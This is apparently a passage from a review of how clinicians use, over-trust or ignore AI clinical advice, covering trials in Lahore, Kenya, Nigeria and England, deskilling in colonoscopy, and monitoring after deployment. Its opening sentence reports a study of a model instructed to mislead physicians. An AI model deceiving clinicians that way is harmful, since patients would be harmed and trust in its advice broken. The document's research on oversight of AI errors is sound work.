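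Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues found that clinical expertise did not clearly protect physicians from a model instructed to mislead them (*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, October 2026).

### Does training help?

A countermeasure that makes clinicians warier can also lead them to reject right advice. This is a real risk with doctors. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject found that people distrust and override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Each countermeasure therefore needs to be tested with both wrong and right advice, but few trials report both results.

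The Lahore trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to protect physicians from accepting wrong advice. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether training helps. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a related trial with the same limitation, since all 60 of its physicians had AI training. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the summary of a talk on this research, credits training with significant gains in diagnostic accuracy but acknowledges that physicians remain vulnerable when the model errs.

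Trained physicians don't seem to reject correct advice wholesale. In Lahore, most of them chose to consult the AI, and those given correct recommendations scored 85%. There was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether the course made them slightly more reluctant to accept good advice.

The content of the training probably matters more than its length. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that teaching people only to resist their biases has had inconsistent results. For example, a doctor who knows that the rivaroxaban dose depends on weight and kidney function has a good chance of asking how old those values are, while one who has learned only that AI makes mistakes still doesn't know where to look for them.

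Training could also give doctors the practice at catching errors that they no longer get from a reliable agent. A doctor who gets 20 answers a day, one in 1,000 of them wrong, needs about four years to see 20 errors. An instructor could plant 20 in an afternoon's cases and show the doctor straight away which ones they missed. The cases would need to include plenty of right answers, and the instructor should score wrongful rejections too, or the doctor may just learn to reject the agent's advice. None of these trials tested such a course.

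### A traffic light from other models

In their next trial, the Lahore team tested cues meant to help physicians recognise when to be suspicious of AI advice (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues when they opened the recommendation panel: the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a coloured light showing a rating of that particular recommendation.

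According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the researchers planned to set the light by having three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation, then averaging the ratings. An average below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy would give a red light, anything between that and 100% would give orange, and 100% would give green. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 92% and 80% would average 89% and turn the light red.

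The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the true benefit could be quite small. The 7.6-point gain is between half and two-thirds of the drop that planted errors caused in physicians' scores in the first trial, but the comparison is loose because the model and the participants were different.

The published summary doesn't separate the cases with right and wrong advice, so it's unclear whether the cues also made physicians reject good recommendations. If all the benefit came from the three flawed cases, physicians gained about 15 points on each. If the cues also lowered scores by five points on each sound case, the gain on each flawed case was about 20. Both would produce the same average, but they would have very different consequences in a clinic where 99% of the advice is right. Qazi and colleagues could settle this by publishing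 the scores for each kind of case.

The trial also can't show which cue produced the effect. It was probably the light, because the overall accuracy figure is the same for every answer and doesn't help doctors decide which ones to check. The accuracy figure could even backfire with newer models. OpenEvidence's Darwin has a perfect MedQA score, so a panel built on that benchmark would show doctors an accuracy of 100%. Under the registered rules, no answer would then be orange, and any answer even slightly short of unanimous certainty would be red.

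Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than real ones. A model with training similar to the agent's may well repeat the agent's own mistake and turn the light green, but there is no particular reason for the three raters to share an error that the researchers inserted. A hospital should therefore test the light on errors that its agent has actually made. The raters will also see the same out-of-date weight as the agent unless the software gives them the full record.

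### Statements of uncertainty

An agent can also attach a confidence level to its answers, such as "low confidence". This helps only if the answers labelled "low confidence" are right less often than the others. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists poor calibration as the main weakness of such statements. AMIE's confidence estimates in Boston were also poorly calibrated.

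A badly calibrated warning makes clinicians reject correct advice. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and labels 200 as uncertain. Clinicians reject half of those 200 and accept everything else. If the labels are no better than random, they fall on 180 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones, so clinicians reject 90 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones. If 80 of the labels fall on wrong recommendations, clinicians reject 60 correct recommendations and 40 wrong ones. Losing 60 correct recommendations to stop 40 errors may be worthwhile for chemotherapy doses but not for minor ailments.

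Clinicians can respond to a warning by checking the advice rather than rejecting it. A warning such as "I found no kidney function result from the past year" is more useful than "70% confident" because it gives the doctor something specific to check. It also does less harm when it is unnecessary, since the doctor can look up the result and then accept the recommendation.

### Making the clinician think first

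Software can force clinicians to reflect before it shows them advice by imposing a delay, asking a question or requiring an answer first. Liu and colleagues note that these measures take extra effort and risk making clinicians rely too little on the advice.

The dermatology study tested one version of this. Chanda and colleagues required physicians to commit to an answer and then judge the sources. The physicians still abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI's answer was wrong, and failed to adopt the AI's right answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own was wrong. They went wrong about a third of the time in each direction, so forced reflection didn't eliminate either problem. It could have made physicians more stubborn, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

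Interrupting only the people who seem not to be thinking might work better. Liu and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly students, who worked on a quiz, a summary and a travel plan with a chatbot. The researchers had planted plausible falsehoods in the chatbot's answers. Participants who caught more of them tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who caught fewer skipped that reading, copied large blocks of text and kept returning to the chatbot's answer. Some had doubts and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the falsehood.

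An EHR could look for similar signs. If a doctor pastes a whole treatment plan into a note within five seconds of it appearing, the software could prompt the doctor for the patient's latest kidney result before saving the note. A doctor who had read and edited the plan would see no prompt, so this should cause fewer needless rejections than a delay for everyone. But these patterns are only correlations in people who weren't clinicians. An experienced doctor may paste a plan quickly because it is obviously right, and nobody has shown that interrupting doctors who paste quickly improves their decisions.

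### Losing the skill to check

All these measures assume that a clinician who pays enough attention could recognise the error. That ability may fade if the agent does most of the work. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Some doctors now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer if missed, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Sánchez.

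The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the result. It compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. After the AI was introduced, doctors may also have chosen to use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the rate among the rest. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

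A larger Norwegian trial didn't confirm this finding. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
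|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unassisted work declined, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors' decline could therefore be temporary, caused by getting used to having help. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on, which would fit this explanation.

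The Norwegian trial can't rule out a serious loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Their detection rate hadn't risen when they used the AI, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning and had been in the study for about two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. A few of them also performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection didn't decline after AI was introduced.

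Spotting a polyp is also quite different from working out why a patient's ankles are swollen, and there is much less evidence about the second kind of skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a model as an answer engine may never develop the habit of generating their own diagnoses, but it bases this partly on opinion pieces and surveys. In the experiment with Chinese medical students, those whose AI had asked questions instead of answering them did better later, which suggests that the tool's design can make a difference.

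Some loss of skill would be acceptable if the agent were reliable and always available, as calculators are. It is harder to accept when clinicians must catch the agent's mistakes or manage alone during software outages.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy, but doctors may miss polyps that the AI would have helped them find. In the Norwegian trial, the AI raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate by 7.6 percentage points. If these doctors switched it off for ten of every 100 colonoscopies, they would find polyps in roughly one fewer patient per 100. That might be worthwhile if the practice maintained the skills they use in the other 90, but nobody has measured how much practice this takes.

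Doctors who use a chat agent can practice without it on past cases, which puts no patient at risk. A doctor could work through five cases a month, then compare the answers with what later happened to the patients. The hospital could track the scores from year to year, which would also directly measure unassisted performance, as Sánchez recommends. Where doctors need to practice on live cases, it makes sense to start with decisions where the agent adds little, such as those experienced doctors make during colonoscopies, and to have a colleague review the result.

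## What happened when clinicians used these tools on real patients

Most experiments on over-reliance use written cases with planted errors. Four studies instead used real patients or their records, and the AI systems made the errors on their own. Two took place in the Kenyan clinics that run AI Consult, one in Nigeria and one in England. The researchers judged the advice in different ways, from reading notes to examining patients, and the results depended heavily on the method.

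### Harm added and removed in Nairobi

Penda Health's clinicians used the first version of AI Consult, which had a button, in 47% of their 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled visits in which the clinician had asked for the most detailed kind of feedback. Kenyan physicians then read the clinician's first notes, GPT-4o's advice and the final notes for 1,469 visits.

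The model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, but in 3.4% the model invented or misread something. Local shorthand caused some of the misreadings. For example, the model took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

| | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% |
| AI recommended something harmful | 115 | 7.8% |
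| Harmful recommendation reached the final notes, fully or partly | 67 | 4.6% |
| Clinician used the advice to remove or reduce an existing risk | 118 | 8.0% |
| Clinician changed nothing in response to the advice | 917 | 62% |

The paper's abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118 visits, but according to its results, clinicians removed the risk in 67 visits and only reduced it in 51. They adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 visits and partly in 42.

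By these counts, the AI's advice lowered a risk in about 80 of every 1,000 visits and added a risk in about 46, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Penda's staff checked follow-up records for the visits with harmful advice and found no patient harmed by it.

The clinicians look like a poor safeguard, however. They let through 58% of the harmful recommendations but acted on good advice in only about 22% of the visits where there was a risk to reduce. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful than on helpful guidance. If that were literally true, the clinicians would have done worse than if they had accepted advice at random.

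Clinicians probably did better than these rates suggest, because they could "adopt" some harmful advice by doing nothing. Of the 115 harmful responses, 37 left out a critical diagnosis. The researchers also audited the responses that reviewers had called major safety concerns, and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who left the notes unchanged was counted as following the harmful advice. To reduce an existing risk, the clinician had to read the advice, agree with it and edit the notes. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits, so this difference inflates the rate at which they adopted harmful advice and lowers the rate at which they adopted advice that reduced a risk.

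It also means some of the 67 harmful recommendations added no new harm. If half only repeated the clinician's own mistake, the AI added a risk in about 34 visits, and the ratio of improvements to added risks rises to 3.5 to 1. But some of the 118 improvements might have happened without the AI, because the clinician may have already planned the change but not yet typed it. In Penda's later shadow-mode data, some red results cleared even though nobody saw an alert.

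The two counts also can't be weighted by severity, because reviewers graded existing risks from mild to life-threatening but harmful advice only as a minor or major concern. One reviewer also gave ten of the 37 major ratings. The number of visits with an existing risk is uncertain too. It was 547 based on reviewers' answers to one question, but their answers to another imply 666, which would lower the 22% to 18%. The AI probably did more good than harm, but the true ratio could easily be twice the reported one, or closer to even.

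Missed opportunities were more common than either. In 362 visits, a quarter of the total, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the AI. In a parallel study, Penda's clinicians reported losing confidence in the tool when its answers didn't suit their clinics, for example when it suggested a drug they couldn't get. A few such answers may have led clinicians to ignore a lot of good advice.

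### The randomised trial of 2025

The safety review had no comparison group, and its reviewers judged the advice from notes. Agweyu and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial at the same 16 clinics. The trial used the second version of AI Consult, which checks every visit automatically, and began days after the earlier study by Korom and colleagues ended. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

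Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two family physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used AI, and a third decided if they disagreed.

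Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. But after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages for the trial, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

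The reversal probably happened because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to return unwell whatever the clinician does, and those clinics have more patients in the AI group, the raw totals will make the AI look worse than it is.

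Two invented clinics show how this works:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic B | 48 of 3,000 (1.6%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both together | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The AI prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but the totals show slightly more failures with AI because three-quarters of the patients in the AI group went to the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. Adjusting for clinician also keeps a few busy clinicians with many failures from dominating the result. Confirming this explanation would require the number of failures in each group at each clinic.

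The adjusted figure, which was the main analysis, is the better estimate. It is still compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, and it deserves some caution because the result changed direction after adjustment. Estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these aren't 14 separate confirmations because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

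The trial was also too small to detect a realistic benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Korom and colleagues had found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. If treatment failures fell by the same proportion, the rate would drop from 2% to about 1.7%, or about three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the trial, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

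Some features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Penda had offered the earlier version of AI Consult across its clinics since February 2024, so many clinicians in the comparison group had probably already learned from it. They also worked alongside colleagues who still had the tool, and a software error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to it.

Two weeks is also a short time to see the effect of a better diagnosis. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described to Michigan Public a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and the cold had cleared up, the trial would probably have recorded a success in its follow-up phone calls.

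No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. These numbers are far too small to rule out a rare harm.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The six family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, either definitely or mostly, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They then judged whether the clinician's response to each alert was justified:

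| Clinician's response | Alerts | Responses the panel found justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 284 (28%) |

Clinicians acted on 77% of the alerts at least in part, but fully followed only 19.5%. The panel thought the main problem was that clinicians followed only part of an alert's advice. For instance, a clinician might add the test that an alert recommended but keep the antibiotic that it advised against.

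The panel found only 18 of the 232 outright rejections justified, so clinicians who rejected an alert were rarely catching an AI mistake. Of the 42 alerts the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate, clinicians followed nine fully and 16 partly, and rejected 17. They followed 60% of these alerts at least in part, close to the 58% in the safety review. The figure for safe and appropriate alerts was 78%, so clinicians distinguished good alerts from bad ones to some extent, though 42 alerts are too few to measure the difference precisely.

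The panel's standard may have been too strict, because its members saw the record but not the patient. A clinician could have had a good reason to keep a treatment but not recorded it. But unrecorded reasons would have to be extremely common to justify most of the 716 responses the panel rejected.

Agweyu and colleagues introduced no incentives to follow the alerts. In the study before the trial, showing clinicians the alerts made little difference until Penda began coaching them. The trial's results may therefore be closer to what most hospitals would get from installing the tool than to the most it can achieve.

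### Second opinions in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had a language model's advice judged by someone who had seen the patient. The study took place at two private clinics in Kano between January and May 2025, with 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who have a three-year diploma. A health worker interviewed the patient and wrote a care plan. The model gave feedback on the plan, and the worker could then revise it.

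A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently, and decided on and provided the treatment without using the AI's feedback. Later, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. Because both plans came from the same worker and the same consultation, differences between workers or patients couldn't distort the comparison.

The workers liked the feedback. They said it helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%.

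The physicians saw almost no improvement, finding an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. These ratings cover only about 450 later patients, because a software fault in the opening weeks had made the physicians always read the original plan first. The revised plans omitted a needed medicine slightly less often (36% against 38%), but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless (about 10 per 100 patients, up from 8).

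To find out why, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the AI's recommendations by whether they would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's or move it further away. The AI had suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plans closer together, 35% would have moved them further apart, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly more likely to follow the helpful ones.

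The averages for each type of suggestion give a more interesting picture:

| Type of suggestion | Followed when it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

The workers had some ability to tell good prescriptions and patient advice from bad, but almost none for laboratory tests, perhaps because an unnecessary test seems harmless. The overall gap of three or four percentage points doesn't show this, because many of the helpful suggestions were about the history and examination, and workers seldom followed those suggestions.

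One worker made things worse by following only part of the AI's advice. The AI had recommended confirming that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug happened to be right, but a worker who did this regularly would treat many people who didn't need it.

Poor information from the workers explains only a little of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the physician's account of the patient's symptoms and examination, its suggestions about tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the worker's plan away from the physician's.

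The workers knew a physician would treat every patient, and they had been told to adopt only advice they agreed with. They might have been more careful, or more hurried, if the decisions had been theirs. They said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so many of the cases were beyond their usual work.

### Ratings of notes and ratings of care

In Nigeria, three academic physicians reviewed the cases of 59 of the patients, with two reviewers for each case. They saw both of the health worker's plans and the treating physician's notes, but never met the patients. The researchers chose these patients because the treating physician had rated the original plan as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

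| Change with AI, in percentage points | Academic physicians who read the notes | Physicians who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −16 | −4, not significant |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −13 | −5, not significant |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8 | −7, not significant |

The academic physicians preferred the revised plan roughly three times as often as the original, while the examining physicians slightly preferred the original. But the two groups' estimates for long-term harm were almost the same, and 59 patients are too few to measure the difference between the groups precisely. The examining physicians' ratings for all 450 patients are better evidence that AI made little difference to care.

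Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI prompted workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians gave it more credit for this than the examining physicians did. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, while the examining physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking tablets. The clinics' instructions to the model also described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition. Both groups could therefore have judged the same plan sensibly and still disagreed.

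Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on either group. The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia. With AI, workers ordered about 30 fewer malaria tests, only one of which would have been positive. That was sensible in the dry season, when malaria is rare. But they also ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection, and each set of extra tests found only one more case. AI did not significantly improve how often patients' planned treatment matched their test results.

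The tests can't settle the argument about blood pressure, however, and they also show that the physicians were an imperfect standard. Of the 49 patients found to have anaemia, the physicians had ordered a test for only four. So an AI suggestion that moved a worker's plan away from the physician's could sometimes have been right.

The Kenyan trial had a similar gap. Its panel reviewed 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But clinicians with AI gave antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever of 38°C or more, compared with 79% in the other group. They made new diagnoses of high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The fever group included only 315 patients, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect on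 their care.

AI can improve notes without improving care because it supplies the reasoning and detail that reviewers look for. Penda's software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record. For example, a clinician might give a child the same medicine as before but record a fuller list of possible diagnoses. Some of the improvement was probably real, though, because better notes can't explain why antibiotics cost an average of 15 cents less per patient in the AI group. That saving was more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

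### Medication reviews in England

Doctors in richer countries have more training and different patients, so the AI's mistakes may be different. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) examined those mistakes in detail in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They gave the coded records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers, and asked it to find unsafe prescribing and propose a solution. An experienced clinician then checked its answers for 277 patients. The study was retrospective, and no doctor acted on the advice.

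The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it identified every problem correctly for only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct solution for 71 of those 121. Its whole answer was therefore right for about a third of the patients who needed a change, and for 46.9% of all patients, including those it correctly didn't flag.

The researchers found 178 failures, which they sorted into five types:

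| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because it interacts with a painkiller, without asking the specialist about the risk of a relapse |
| Applying a guideline that doesn't suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four types of heart medicine in a frail woman of 80 who had stopped them nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Stopping one of two ramipril tablets that together made up the intended dose |
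| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Stating that a heart drug contained an opioid |
| Choosing an unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so giving the model a better drug reference would have prevented few of them. Some of the others reflect how the researchers set up the test. The records contained no free-text notes, where a doctor would usually explain why a frail patient had stopped her tablets. The researchers also required a specific action and discouraged vague advice in their instructions, which may have encouraged the model to act too soon.

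But better instructions wouldn't have prevented every mistake. The prompt told the model that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, and told it to consider whether the patient was near the end of life, but the model still made mistakes about both.

The researchers estimated that if doctors had carried out the recommendations without review, 48% of the failures would have caused no harm and 44% only mild harm. About 7.5% of the failures could have caused moderate harm, and one could have caused severe harm. The sample deliberately included many people with complicated prescriptions, and the model did worse for them. Its average score was 0.83 out of 1 for people on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

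The study also produced accidental evidence that a model's answer may influence the reviewer. The clinician read the model's answer while judging each case, and in 95.7% of cases agreed with it on whether the patient needed a change. When the researchers ran the model again on the same patients, its answers often changed. They calculated that a fresh run would match the clinician's verdicts only about 87.8% of the time. A reviewer unaffected by the answer on the screen should agree with both runs about equally often. The eight-point gap suggests that the clinician, a medication safety expert who had no part in building the system, had anchored on the model's answers.

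The perfect detection rate is doubtful because a reviewer who sees an answer of "no problem" may stop looking for problems. A second expert could have tested this by judging the records without seeing the model's answers, but restrictions on data access made it hard to add this second reviewer.

### What clinicians filtered out

The three African studies give very different acceptance rates, partly because they count different things:

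| Study | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2024 | 58% of harmful recommendations reached the notes, at least in part | Clinicians used it to reduce a risk in about 22% of visits that had one |
| Kenya, 2025 | Clinicians followed 60% of unsafe or inappropriate red alerts, at least in part | Clinicians followed 78% of safe and appropriate red alerts, at least in part |
| Nigeria, 2025 | Workers followed 34% of suggestions that moved them away from the physician's plan | Workers followed 37% of suggestions that brought them closer |

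The Nigerian workers rejected about two-thirds of the unhelpful suggestions and nearly two-thirds of the helpful ones, mostly because they were reluctant to change their plans. The same reluctance probably explains much of the result from Kenya in 2024, when clinicians left harmful advice out of their notes in 48 visits but failed to use helpful advice in 362.

Clinicians in Kenya caught some serious errors. In one case from the safety review, the AI made an unsafe recommendation, and the clinician overruled it, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. But in another, the clinician followed the AI's bad advice and prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic. None of the studies shows that clinicians reliably reject bad advice.

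The English study can't show how often doctors would catch the model's errors, but its list of failures suggests which ones they would catch. A British doctor would probably recognise at once that two ramipril tablets make up one dose. A doctor who knows the frail 80-year-old woman would be unlikely to restart four types of heart medicine. The error of stopping a drug abruptly is easier to miss, because the recommendation has the right aim and the doctor may agree with it before thinking about how to carry it out. Problems the model never mentioned are the hardest to catch, such as a patient on methotrexate who should also have been taking folic acid.

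### Physicians in richer health systems

Physicians are probably better at recognising wrong advice than health workers with three years of training. They also make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, so they could benefit less from it. Richard Riley, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, told the University of Birmingham that researchers still need to evaluate whether the findings apply in higher-income settings, where standards of care are already high.

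More training doesn't remove the problem. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians whose first answer was right kept it about 65% of the time when the AI was wrong. There were few such cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 78%. That may be better than the Kenyan clinicians' 42%, but the physicians were answering multiple-choice questions and had no patients waiting.

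Familiarity with the problem may matter as much as the level of training. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports a small study in which nine primary care physicians wrote plans and could revise them after reading AI advice. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones. On the specialist cases, the share of recommended steps in their plans rose from about 30% to 60%. Accepting more help with an unfamiliar problem makes sense, but physicians are also least able to spot mistakes in such cases.

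That study has the same weakness as the ratings of notes. It scored plans by how many evidence-based recommendations they included, and an AI can list every possible test with no effort. A physician who left out a low-value test because the patient could safely wait would have lost points for a good decision.

Clinicians in better-equipped settings can also stop using a tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in the emergency department of a specialist hospital, where staff introduced the tool safely but used it less and less over four weeks.

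### Newer models

Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, and the English study used a model from August 2025. Current models would give less harmful advice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that leading models already outscored local clinicians in Rwanda by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, using written cases.

If a newer model gave harmful advice in 1% of visits instead of 7.8%, and clinicians still let 58% of it through, about six harmful recommendations per 1,000 visits would reach the notes, compared with 46 in the safety review. Clinicians would still leave helpful advice unused in roughly 250 of every 1,000 visits if they otherwise behaved as they did in 2024. Under-reliance would harm patients far more than over-reliance, unless the harmful recommendations were much more serious than the missed helpful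 ones.

Better models won't fix every failure in the English study either. A model that reads free-text notes could detect that a patient is receiving palliative care, and one that can ask questions could check whether she still takes a drug before recommending that she stop. But no model has access to a conversation that nobody recorded, so the clinician has to supply the missing fact. The physicians in Kano could do this because they had examined the patient before they read either plan.

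## Monitoring the agent and its reviewers after launch

The panels in Kenya and the physicians in Kano judged advice for a few months with research funding. A hospital that runs an agent for years has to learn much the same things from software logs and a modest amount of staff time. It has to monitor both the agent's errors and the clinicians' ability to catch them, because either can get worse without the other changing.

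### What to measure

The most informative measures are still the rates at which clinicians follow right and wrong advice. To measure these rates, reviewers draw a random sample of recommendations, judge whether each one was right without knowing what the clinician did, and then look up the clinician's response. They also need the clinician's plan from before the advice appeared. Without that plan, a clinician who ignores the agent and keeps a bad plan can look like one who followed bad advice, as in the first Kenyan review.

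Between these samples, most hospitals will rely on cheaper measures, and a good-looking number can have a bad explanation:

| Result | Good explanation | Bad explanation | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rarely follow wrong advice | They spot the errors | They reject most advice | How often they follow right advice |
| Few edits to drafts | The drafts are good | Nobody reads them | Time on screen, and errors in a sample of unedited drafts |
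| Review gets faster | Clinicians know where to look | They have stopped looking | Errors missed before and after the change |
| Few overrides | The agent is usually right | Disagreeing takes too many clicks | Independent review of accepted advice |
| Few harm reports | There is little harm | Nobody notices or reports it | A search for return visits and reversed prescriptions |

Even a simple edit rate depends on what counts as using a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 physicians at a large academic hospital for 16 weeks. The physicians chose the AI's draft over a blank page in 58% of replies and kept a substantial part of it in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies.

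Physicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took 153 seconds per reply, compared with 157 seconds for replies written from scratch. This is disappointing if the goal was to save time, but mildly reassuring about oversight, because physicians who approved drafts without reading them would have finished much faster.

A hospital can compare how much clinicians edit the agent's drafts with how long they spend reviewing them. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a 160-word draft takes about 40 seconds. A clinician who approves one unchanged after five seconds hasn't read it. Spending 40 seconds doesn't prove that the clinician read it, because a phone call or other interruption may have taken up the time.

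It is worth recording why clinicians override the agent if they can give a reason with a single click. Four choices might be enough: the agent had a fact wrong, it lacked context, its advice wasn't practical here, or the patient declined. A wrong fact points to a software fault, and impractical advice points to instructions that don't suit the clinic. Because these reasons cover only rejected advice, asking clinicians now and then why they accepted a recommendation would show whether they had checked anything.

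### What a clean audit of 100 cases can show

Soon after Penda Health launched the first version of AI Consult in 2024, its quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases. According to Korom and colleagues, the team scored each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to judge. None of the other 99 outputs was rated harmful: 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3.

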